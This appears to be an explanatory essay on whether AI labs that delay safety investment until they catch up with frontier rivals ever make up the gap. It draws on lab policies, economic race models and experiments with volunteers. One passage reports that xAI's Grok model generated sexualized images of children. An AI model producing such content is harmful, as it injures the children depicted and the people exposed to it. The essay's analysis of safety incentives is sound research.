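# Does putting off safety investment until an AI lab has caught up ever work?

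## What it means to put off safety until a lab has caught up

AI labs are companies that train large, general-purpose AI models. A few of them lead at any time, and people in the field call this leading edge the frontier. Other labs trail by months or years and spend heavily to catch up. While they are behind, they must decide how much money, staff and computing power to put into preventing harm. Some put in little and expect to invest seriously once their models match the best.

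Deferral here means choosing to keep safety spending, staff and authority low until capability parity, the point at which a company's best model roughly matches its rivals' leading models. Companies tend to announce their own parity. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called his company's newest model "very competitive with frontier models." How an outsider could measure such a claim is a separate problem. A lab that defers may also make a catch-up commitment, a promise to raise safety investment to a stated level at a stated time or capability.

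A lab that defers safety does little safety work while it is catching up, then has to make up the difference all at once. This is different from spending on safety in proportion to risk. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta promised an approach to safety that "scales with the technology", so that protections keep pace as models improve. A lab that keeps such a promise adds some safety work at every step. While the models are weak, the two approaches can look much alike from outside.

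### What safety investment buys

Safety investment at an AI lab includes staff, computing power, tests before release, security, and the authority to delay a launch. Each supports the lab's safety practices, which are the routines, roles, tools and rules it uses to prevent harm.

Safety staff do varied work. Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, divides its own efforts into security (preventing theft of or tampering with models), safeguards (preventing dangerous use), alignment (ensuring that models do not cause harm autonomously) and policy. Safety staff need computing power and have to compete for it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a lab that splits a growing stock of computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. A processor that runs a safety experiment is not training the next model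 or serving a paying user, and both losses hurt a lab that is behind. In one baseline case in Gan's model, shifting computing power from customers to safety research, with more of the shift coming early, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent.

Tests before release take skill as well as time. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing and found that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step. A weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Security is more like ordinary corporate spending, though it requires many measures. Anthropic's plans at that time included requiring a second person's approval before any employee could reach the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), planting decoy weights to trap intruders, and sweeping its offices for listening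 devices. A lab that puts off safety might well buy much of this early anyway, because the weights are also its most valuable trade secret.

Authority over development and deployment costs less money and may be harder to get. A lab can employ many safety researchers without giving anyone that authority. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, wrote in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that developing AI responsibly includes being willing to delay a release or abandon a project. Some labs write this into a safety framework, a published set of rules for testing for dangerous capabilities and for what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a named officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions based on risk and oversees whether the policy has enough resources.

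### The case for waiting

No major lab appears to have published a policy of putting off safety until it has caught up. People at labs have published premises that could be combined into a respectable case for doing so, but mostly to defend other decisions, such as building frontier models at all or declining to pause alone.

A weaker model adds little risk when stronger ones are already on the market, because it gives a would-be attacker little that they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic reasoned similarly about its first model. According to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and began to release it only when the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. Similar thinking appears in proposals for regulation. Anthropic (2026) suggested that legal duties apply only to developers whose models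 take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and who also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. However, those thresholds depend on a lab's size rather than its rank, so they would include a rich lab in third or fifth place, and most labs with a serious plan to catch up are rich.

A lab might also wait because it has no models worth studying yet. Anthropic made this argument in 2023 to explain why a company worried about AI would build frontier models. It said that many of the most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is debate, in which models argue against each other so that a judge can assess their answers. Anthropic added that researchers need to see how methods behave as models grow, and that if large models are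 dangerous, only work on large models will prove it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

This is probably the best argument for deferral, but it is getting weaker. Amodei was writing about the whole field in 2023, and he adds that Anthropic always devoted a substantial share of its effort to risks. A lab a year behind the frontier in late 2026 has far stronger models than anyone had in 2023, so the comparison with bacteria is a much weaker excuse for waiting. The argument also applies only to research, not to securing the weights or deciding who can stop a launch.

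Another reason labs give for catching up first is influence. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that to be effective it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", and that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI (2025) repeated the line in a letter to California's attorney general. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky (2026), the Anthropic employee who led the rewriting of its policy, adds in a personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that legislators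 find it much easier to require what developers already do, so leading labs' practices have a fair chance of becoming law.

Responsible development also costs money. Askell and colleagues list data curation, testing, research on social effects and sometimes new technical work, and note that a company may never earn back what it spends on them. The cost is highest when being first is worth most. A lab with revenue and a lead can absorb it, and Anthropic's current policy explicitly links caution to having a lead. If the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, it commits to delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. It makes a similar commitment if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. Outside those two cases it would "strongly consider" pausing but does not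 promise to. The problem for someone defending deferral is that the first commitment depends on a lead, which a lab that has only caught up does not have.

Finally, early work may aim at the wrong hazards. Anthropic warned in 2023 that researchers working without real systems could "over-anchor on problems that never arise", and Karnofsky gives an example from inside the company. Its early policy led staff to concentrate on protecting model weights, particularly by limiting how much data could leave the network, and he worries that less glamorous security work was neglected as a result. A lab that started later could avoid such mistakes. Askell and colleagues describe the general advantages of entering a market late, including free use of the front-runner's research, better information and clearer regulation, all of which could plausibly apply to safety methods. But Anthropic learned from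 its mistakes by doing the work, and a lab that waits will lack that practice even if it can read about them.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, looks like a case of a lab that acted this way without stating it as policy. One former employee called it "stuck in the catch-up phase" and its safety work a "dead org", in reporting by The Verge that Futurism's *Safety Last* relays, and a former engineer makes a similar allegation in a lawsuit covered by Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). It is not a clean example. According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, one source said that Musk viewed safety measures as censorship, in which case the company may not have been waiting for parity at all.

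### The case against, and some terms for it

A lab that waits is still hiring people, deciding whom to promote and settling how launches get approved, and by the time it catches up, many of its staff will have done well under those arrangements. Karnofsky's account of how Anthropic made its models harder to trick into helping with weapons shows what a latecomer would have to build. Engineers had to fit filters into production systems, other staff had to deal with annoyed customers and rule on exemptions, and outside partners had to run the same filters. This work involved departments with different managers and priorities, and a latecomer can't get the ability to do it from published research. Catching up is also unlikely to ease the pressure to hurry. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a race with no finishing line, in which the incentive to hurry is strongest when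 the gap between companies is small, as it is at parity. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier companies described "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone, and in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders said the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. OpenAI's Charter, the source of the argument about influence, also expresses concern that the late stage of development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". The lab also decides for itself when it has caught up. A critic replying to Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong objected that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time, and the same objection applies to a promise to invest in safety after catching up.

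Putting off safety could have lasting effects on a lab. One possible effect is what organizational researchers call imprinting, where an organization keeps features it took on during a formative period, usually its founding. For example, a lab whose first hundred employees joined to win a race may go on hiring and promoting people like them long after it has caught up.

In path dependence, early choices make later alternatives steadily harder to adopt. If engineers build a release process without safety tests, the tests become harder to add each time another product team plans around the speed of that process.

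Decoupling is a lasting gap between an organization's formal policy and what it does. A lab could publish a safety framework after catching up, satisfy regulators and customers with it, and go on launching models as before.

The thing to hope for is an embedded practice, one that changes decisions and survives pressure, new leaders and budget cuts.

### Four tests of whether deferral worked

A company can raise its safety budget and change nothing else, so "worked" needs breaking up.

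1. The investment arrived. After parity, the lab raised its safety staff, computing power, testing, security and authority to the level it had promised or, if it had promised nothing, to about the level of rivals that started early.
2. It changed decisions. Someone delayed a launch, altered a model or dropped a project because of what the safety staff found.
3. It lasted under pressure. The practice was still there after a rival's big release, a change of chief executive or a round of cuts.
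4. Harm fell, counting the harm done during the wait.

Budgets and headcounts can settle the first test if the company discloses them. The second is harder for outsiders to judge, because a lab that never delays a launch may have either safe models or a powerless safety team.

The third test needs a comparison with labs that did not wait, because labs that invest early also abandon safety practices. Anthropic adopted its policy in September 2023, and in February 2026 it gave up the implied commitment to pause on its own if it could not keep risk low. Karnofsky defends the change as fixing a bad design. He writes that under the old rules, staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that models fell short of the dangerous thresholds, because finding otherwise could have forced the company to stop. His critics see a broken promise. Either way, when a lab that adopted a practice late abandons it,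 the delay may not be the reason.

The fourth test matters most to people outside the company, but the evidence for it is usually the worst, because nobody can observe how much harm the same lab would have done had it invested early. The test also covers harms that the argument about weak models leaves out. xAI's model, Grok, did not need to be the most capable model in the world to generate sexualized images of children. Better safeguards added after a lab catches up would not help the people its model had already hurt.

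## What race models say about safety at parity

Economists and other researchers have built simple mathematical models of races to develop dangerous technology. They describe the race with a few quantities, then work out what each competitor would do if it followed its own interest and expected its rivals to do the same. The models show how the incentive to be careful changes with the distance between competitors, which matters here because a lab that defers safety is promising to invest in it once that distance has closed. They cannot predict what a particular lab will do.

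### A race decided by one score

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and total safety cancels out one unit of capability. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

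A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by an amount Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race. If it chooses s and wins, the runner-up gets s(1 − e), the chance of avoiding disaster times the value of a rival's success. To overtake, the runner-up has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then win and get about s − Δ. The runner-up is indifferent between overtaking and losing when

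s − Δ = s(1 − e),

which simplifies to s = Δ/e. At any higher level of safety, the leader would tempt the runner-up to overtake. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader's level is s = min(1, Δ/e), the same formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. With enmity at 0.5, it works out as follows.

| Leader's lead | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
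| 0 (parity) | 0 | 100% |

If the leader is ahead by 0.1, for example, the runner-up gets 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 by losing. To win, it would have to cut its safety to 0.1, and its payoff would still be 0.1.

At parity, the amount of enmity doesn't matter as long as there is some. If two level teams both chose a safety level of 0.6, either could guarantee a win by dropping to 0.59. The other would then drop to 0.58, and neither would have a reason to stop until safety reached zero.

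The model partly supports the argument that a lab which is far behind adds little risk. In the model, only the winner's precautions affect the chance of disaster, so a distant laggard's carelessness does no harm. But the laggard raises the risk as it gets close, because the leader responds by cutting its own safety. With enmity at 0.5, the leader goes from complete safety to none as the laggard closes the last half-unit of the gap.

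### A promise that falls due at parity

Suppose the lagging lab has promised to adopt full safety at parity, and its rival believes it. The temptation to break the promise grows as the gap closes and is greatest at parity, when the lab is supposed to keep it. A lab half a unit behind gains nothing by cutting safety, since it would have to halve its safety to win, and winning that way is worth 0.5, the same as letting a safe rival win. A lab that is 0.1 behind could win with a safety level of 0.9 and get 0.9 instead of 0.5. At parity a tiny cut is enough to win, and the lab gets almost 1 instead of 0.5.

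However, the lab would benefit from a binding promise to keep its safety high. A single rival at parity would then need to cut safety only slightly to win, so disaster would be unlikely and the lab would get about 0.5. Without a binding promise, the rival can foresee that the lab may change its mind, and both get 0 if they undercut each other all the way down. A third lab at parity would also remove the promise's benefit, because the two labs that had not made one would keep undercutting each other.

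A promise to share profits may hold up better. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge by firms to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. The pledge makes losing less painful, so it works like lower enmity. In the model, firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities. But the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, and a partial pledge changes nothing at exact parity, because the capability gap is zero and dividing it by a smaller enmity still gives zero.

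The parity result also depends on labs knowing each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues solved two other versions of the model, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which it doesn't know even that. Parity has no special role in either, because teams can't see the gap between them and so can't react to it. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give an average chance of disaster of 42 percent when teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own, 56 percent when they know only their own, and zero when they know neither. Real AI labs can test each other's released models but know much less about what their rivals are running internally.

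### What changes when the race goes on

In the Armstrong model, each team chooses its safety level once, one finish decides the outcome, and no team learns anything during the race. So the result at parity is less general than the formula makes it look.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modeled a race of many rounds in which developers earn a modest benefit each round and the winner gets a large prize at the end. Developers who skip safety move faster, by a factor of 1.5 in the main example, but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing well. When the race is short and the prize is much larger than the earnings per round, skipping safety becomes the dominant strategy unless the probability of a setback is above about 78 percent. In a long race the regular earnings matter more, and safe developers generally do better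 as long as skipping safety is likely enough to cause a setback or be detected. So a lab that has steady revenue at parity and expects a long race has more reason to keep its promise to invest in safety than one that expects the next model to decide the race. Real people may not calculate or imitate as these models assume, so researchers have also run such races in the laboratory.

A desperate lab could be more dangerous just before it reaches parity than at parity. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), two states can deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits until it has caught up to deploy the technology. If they are bitter rivals and the laggard is close behind, it deploys while still behind, and the shared risk falls when it draws level. This is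 a reason to want rivals level, but a poor argument for deferring safety investment, because the lab would be cutting corners during the same period in which it had put safety off.

### When waiting is worth it

Deferral looks better once we account for learning. An irreversible investment may be worth postponing if the investor will soon know more, and economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open "option value". The case for deferral is that a lab can target its safety work better once it reaches parity.

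A small example shows what has to be true. A safety programme costs 1. It prevents harm worth 4 if it targets the right hazard and nothing if it targets the wrong one. A lab that acts today has an even chance of choosing correctly, so it can expect 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1. A lab that waits until the right hazard is obvious can expect 4 − 1 = 3, if it actually goes ahead. Let q be the probability that it does, and h the harm that early work would have prevented during the wait. Waiting wins when

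3q − h > 1.

If the wait does no harm, the lab needs only a better than one-in-three chance of keeping its promise for waiting to be the better choice. If the wait does harm worth 1, the chance must be better than two in three. More generally, waiting is better when q(B − C) − h > pB − C, where q is the chance that the lab keeps its promise, h is the harm done by waiting, p is the chance of aiming correctly today, B is the harm prevented and C is the cost. Poor aim today therefore favours waiting, while harm during the wait and weak follow-through count against it. The undercutting at parity described above is a reason to expect weak follow-through.

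The example also assumes that the lab will learn which hazard matters without doing any safety work. If it can learn only by doing that work, a lab that waits will still have only an even chance of targeting the right hazard when it reaches parity. Waiting then can never be better than investing at the start, because the most the lab can expect is 1, which it could have had at the start. A lab could also spend a little early to learn and save the large investment for later, which may well work better than either investing everything at the start or waiting to spend anything.

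Extra computing power may not make up for lost time either. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that a lab gets half of its normal safety learning without dedicating any computing power to it. The other half has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the share of computing power that goes to safety makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. If a lab gives safety no computing power for a year and then four times the normal share, it ends the first year with six months' worth of safety knowledge and needs another full year to catch up with a lab that gave safety the normal share throughout. Over the two years it devotes twice the normal share to safety on average, yet it is behind until the end. Gan chose these values for illustration and did not estimate them from data, but in any model with diminishing returns, a late burst of computing power produces less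 learning than the same amount spread evenly.

Competition can also destroy the value of waiting. In Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), two rivals decide when to deploy an AI that gives the winner nearly everything. The probability that the AI is safe, π, rises with the time τ spent on safety research according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where e is now the mathematical constant and λ is the speed of learning. Patience should therefore pay. Suppose the prize is worth V, deployment costs I, a disaster costs each side D and the loser gets no share of the prize. The two payoffs are

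deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

coming second: −(1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. A player deploys as soon as V exceeds I/π, however bad the disaster would be. But deployment has a positive expected value only if V exceeds the break-even point, (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With π = 0.5, I = 1 and D = 10, the players race for any prize above 2, while the break-even point is 12. If D rises to 100, they still race for any prize above 2, but the break-even point rises to 102. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

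This result relies on the strong assumption that if one player holds back, the other deploys at once with the same chance of disaster. If holding back led the rival to slow down too, the disaster term would no longer cancel. The model also provides little support for deferring safety investment. Waiting is valuable in Tan's model because players use the time to do safety research, which a deferring lab postpones.

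### Races in which labs watch each other

In two models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, rivals can slow down together. In their *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to a top speed of 1. A safety threshold, which might stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk stays constant or grows with the firm's distance above the threshold. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

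The firms' behavior depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race from the threshold. Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and cannot sustain restraint. Above (1 − g)α, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. Between the two values, either can happen. In one of the paper's examples, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Both firms would prefer to pace together, but a leader that slows down alone, against a rival that never will, gets 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit. That is slightly less than the 0.3448 it gets by racing on, and the difference is enough to keep the race going.

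When pacing does work, the follower races until it catches up. The leader may race a little further before waiting for the follower, and the two then advance together at the pace safety allows. Joint restraint therefore begins at parity, the reverse of what happens in the Armstrong model. This model has no final prize, and each firm can observe and respond to the other's actions. Supporters of deferral could reasonably find this result somewhat encouraging.

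But the result depends on how fast safety advances. Take a constant hazard of 0.3 above the threshold, with α and β as before. If safety advances at 0.9 of the firms' top speed, the boundaries are 0.1 and 0.2, and constant racing is not an equilibrium. If safety advances at only 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the firms race. Neither firm controls the speed of safety in this model, but AI labs do a good deal of the world's safety research, so several labs deferring at once could plausibly slow the threshold and make a race at parity more likely. Tied firms pause if they are only a little above the threshold but keep racing if they are far above it, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and expose them to risk the whole time. Labs that put off safety until parity could therefore be so far above the threshold by then that pausing is no longer in their interest.

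In a further version, each firm keeps a new model internal for a fixed lag before deploying it, and its rival can't see the model until then. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead equal to the lag times 1 − g, so with g = 0.5 and a lag of six months, it gains three months of full-speed progress. Pacing can last at any lag when the hazard is high, but only at a short enough lag when the hazard is moderate. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to internal models could shorten the lag.

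This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that teams are safest when they know nothing, but information has different effects in the two models. In a race decided by one choice, a team can use it to work out how many corners it must cut to win. If the race continues, a firm can see that its rival has sped up and respond, which makes speeding up less attractive. The continuing race looks closer to the AI industry in 2026, where labs release models every few months.

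Whether firms stop racing also depends on how much they trust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), stopping is permanent, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. When the danger is high, a firm wants to stop only if the other will. If trust is low, both race until disaster. If trust is moderate, they might stop immediately or never. Detecting quickly that a rival has stopped does not always help, because a firm may then prefer to wait for the other to stop first. A lab that has spent years neglecting safety to catch up has probably given its rivals little reason to think it will stop.

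### How much each motive contributes

A lab at parity might hurry because it is impatient, because other labs would bear most of the harm it causes, or because it wants to win. Gan tries to separate these motives with a model of three equally capable labs. The model runs from the point when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a constant share of its computing power for capability research and devotes a fixed 5 percent to safety. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

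| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan measures each motive by how much a one-month delay would have to reduce cumulative hazard before a lab accepted it. A lab in the race requires a reduction of about 8.3 percentage points. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points, the harm that falls on other labs for another 0.5, and the prize for the remaining 7.5 or so. Under a common rule, a reduction of only 0.25 points would be enough.

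There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and set the strength of the contest to produce that behaviour, so the prize had to explain whatever the other motives did not. The result also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but removing it after making each lab count all the harm from its own research closes only 39 percent. The average is 65 percent, and it falls to 44 if the starting probability of catastrophe is 25 percent instead of 75. The prize is plainly a large part of why these labs race, but we can't conclude from the model that it is the main reason.

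A lab that catches up also adds a competitor to the race. In the same calculation, two racing labs face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe and three face 75 percent, even though an extra lab in Gan's model adds danger only by changing how fast the labs go. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that when more firms divide the same total resources, they shift spending from safety to speed. It also finds that ways of committing firms in advance can help in some circumstances.

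If all three labs in Gan's model kept a catch-up commitment by raising safety from 5 to 25 percent of their computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent. The labs would respond to the lower risk by racing harder. Capability research would take the other 75 percent of their computing power, leaving none to serve customers, which no real company could keep up for long. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, the probability would be about 4 percent. If one lab alone slowed to the pace of that rule, its rivals would cut capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the probability would still be 57 percent.

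## Laboratory experiments on racing and on late changes of habit

A lab that has caught up with its rivals can keep a promise about safety only if it stops cutting corners to compete with them and gets its staff to change their habits together. Researchers have studied each problem by having volunteers play simple games for small sums of money. No experiment appears to have tested a catch-up commitment directly.

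### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired online volunteers and told them they represented rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe move took a player one step forward and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps. An Unsafe move also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

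Only a player who won or tied faced danger from Unsafe moves. If that player had chosen Unsafe every time, the chance of losing everything earned in the race was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. The chance was proportionally lower if the player had chosen Unsafe only some of the time.

In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright and can expect 99 points even in the 90 percent version. This resembles the temptation to undercut a level rival in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. If both players choose Unsafe every time, each can expect 61 points in the 10 percent version, 27 in the 60 percent version and 7 in the 90 percent version.

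The results supported neither of the study's preregistered hypotheses, which the researchers had recorded before collecting data. The researchers expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both versions from the second round on. They also expected each player's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict how that player raced, but they detected no such relationship.

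Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent version after seeing these results. Its players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, which is significantly more in a simple comparison but not in regressions that control for players' backgrounds. In the added version, 69 percent of players were South African, compared with 34 percent in the other two.

The study's findings about rivals and race position are therefore exploratory. The researchers looked for patterns after their predictions had failed, and patterns found that way are more likely to be flukes. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 players.

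The clearest pattern is that players copied each other. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one, controlling for the player's own last move and position in the race. This estimate is uncertain, because the comparable effect is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance in the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, which gives each pair of players its own baseline. However, copying would make paired players behave alike, so the baseline may be absorbing some of the effect.

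Players who opened with Unsafe also had about 34 percent higher odds of choosing it in later rounds. When the regression accounts for what happened in the previous round, the figure falls to 24 percent and is no longer significant at the 5 percent level.

Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that some people open with Unsafe and then copy their rival's last move. Two players who both do this never return to Safe, even though each would switch if the other did so first. In a simulation where successful strategies spread quickly, this strategy does best when the maximum risk is 60 percent. At 90 percent, it does worse than one that opens with Safe and then copies. The researchers chose the strategies after seeing how people had played, so the simulation helps to explain the results but adds little independent evidence for them.

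### Whether getting ahead makes players safer

Someone who puts off safety hopes to be careful once they are no longer under pressure to catch up. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that falling behind makes people more likely to choose Unsafe and being ahead makes them less likely to. Their fullest regression supports this mainly for players in pairs where both had just chosen Safe.

The regression measures effects in log-odds, where a negative number means that Unsafe becomes less likely. For each step that a player is ahead, the effect is −0.296 if both players chose Safe in the previous round. If only the player chose Unsafe, we add 0.466, which gives 0.170. If only the rival chose Unsafe, we add 0.218, which gives −0.078. If both did, we add both numbers and subtract 0.183, which gives 0.205.

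| Moves in the previous round | Effect of each step ahead (log-odds) | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | 26% lower |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | 8% lower |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | 19% higher |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | 23% higher |

So there is no sign that players who were already racing unsafely became safer as they moved ahead, but we can't conclude that they became more reckless either. The adjustment of 0.466 is statistically significant (p = 0.011), but Fernández Domingos and Han give no margins of error for the totals, and the two positive totals may well be no different from zero. The −0.296 is only just significant (p = 0.048), and it isn't significant in the regression that leaves out the first move or in the analysis planned in advance. In simpler regressions that estimate a single effect of race position, players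 who were ahead were no safer.

Part of the difficulty is that positions were not assigned at random. A player can get one step ahead only by choosing Unsafe two more times than the rival, so the leaders include many of the people who were most inclined to choose Unsafe from the start. This could hide a tendency for players to choose Unsafe less often once they are ahead.

The same regression gives more encouraging results for players who were level. Their odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after both players had chosen Unsafe as after both had chosen Safe. But when only the player had chosen Unsafe, the odds were no higher than after two Safe moves. If companies behave the same way, which is far from certain, a lab that catches up with careful rivals is more likely to become more careful itself than one that catches up with reckless rivals.

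The rules also removed all risk for the loser. In the 90 percent version, a player facing a rival who always chose Unsafe would have done better to lose on purpose. In a nine-round race, playing Safe once would have earned 16.6 points, compared with an expected 6.8 for choosing Unsafe every round. A lab that loses a real race may still be harmed by a disaster the winner causes.

### Groups that begin small

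Many safety practices depend on the least careful person involved. If one team releases a model without testing it, the other teams' care may make little difference. Economists study such situations with the weak-link game, in which everyone chooses a level of effort and the group's result depends on the lowest choice.

Roberto Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), used a version in which students chose a number from 1 to 7 in each round. Each student's payoff in dollars was

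0.20 + 0.20 × (lowest choice in the group) − 0.10 × (own choice).

If everyone chooses 7, each person earns 90 cents, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns 30 cents. A player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 loses 30 cents. Nobody can gain by slacking while the others work hard, but one nervous player who does so reduces everyone's earnings.

In five sessions, 12 students played together from the start, and the lowest choice fell to 1 each time. Weber began 12 other sessions with two players and added the rest slowly, almost always one at a time. In nine of these sessions, the newcomers had seen the results of all the earlier rounds. In the other three, they had waited in another room and did not know the results.

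Nearly all the pairs settled on 7 before anyone joined them. Of the nine groups whose newcomers knew the group's history, three were still at 7 when they reached 12 players, three had fallen, one each to 5, 4 and 3, and three had fallen to 1. The three groups whose newcomers didn't know the history were all at 1 by the time they had eight players.

These are small numbers. Players in a session influence each other, so we should probably count each session as one observation. If we do, the advantage of the informed groups over those that started large is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Still, no group that started with 12 players ever got above 4, so the groups that stayed at 7 are hard to dismiss.

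The experiment gives some support to investing in safety early, but good early habits were not enough. A third of the groups lost them completely, even though they grew slowly and showed newcomers the group's history. One group developed a habit of getting worse. Its lowest choice fell by one when it grew, and after a while several players lowered their choices in advance. In a related experiment that Weber describes, four volunteers acting as managers decided how fast their groups would grow. All four grew their groups too fast at first and saw results drop, but two started again more slowly and succeeded. A lab hurrying to catch up might find it hard to start again more slowly.

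Large, careful groups may also form without an experimenter making them grow slowly. In *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players leave their groups and let groups merge. Large groups with high effort formed in most of the communities in their sessions. Small groups set the standard first, and doubters eventually accepted it.

Weber points out that his results don't show how to fix a group that is already large and stuck in bad habits. A lab that has put off investing in safety is closer to that situation.

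### Groups that begin badly

Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, deliberately got groups stuck, then tried to rescue them. Students in Barcelona and Cleveland played employees of four-person "firms" that stayed together for 30 rounds. In each round, every employee chose 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours of effort. Each hour cost the employee 5 points, and all four received a bonus for each hour put in by the employee who worked least.

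For the first ten rounds the bonus was 6 points an hour, barely more than the cost of 5. In a firm stuck at zero, an employee who moved up to 10 hours would lose 50 points if anyone else stayed at zero and gain only 10 if everyone did the same. The move made financial sense only if each of the other three was at least 94 percent likely to make it too. By the tenth round, the lowest effort was zero in 45 of the 58 firms in the analysis.

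Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 points in 48 of the firms, 38 of which had been stuck at zero. Ten rounds later, all four employees were working the full 40 hours in 15 of those 38 firms, another 12 had partly improved, and 11 were still at zero. In the firms where the bonus stayed at 6, average minimum effort stayed about the same.

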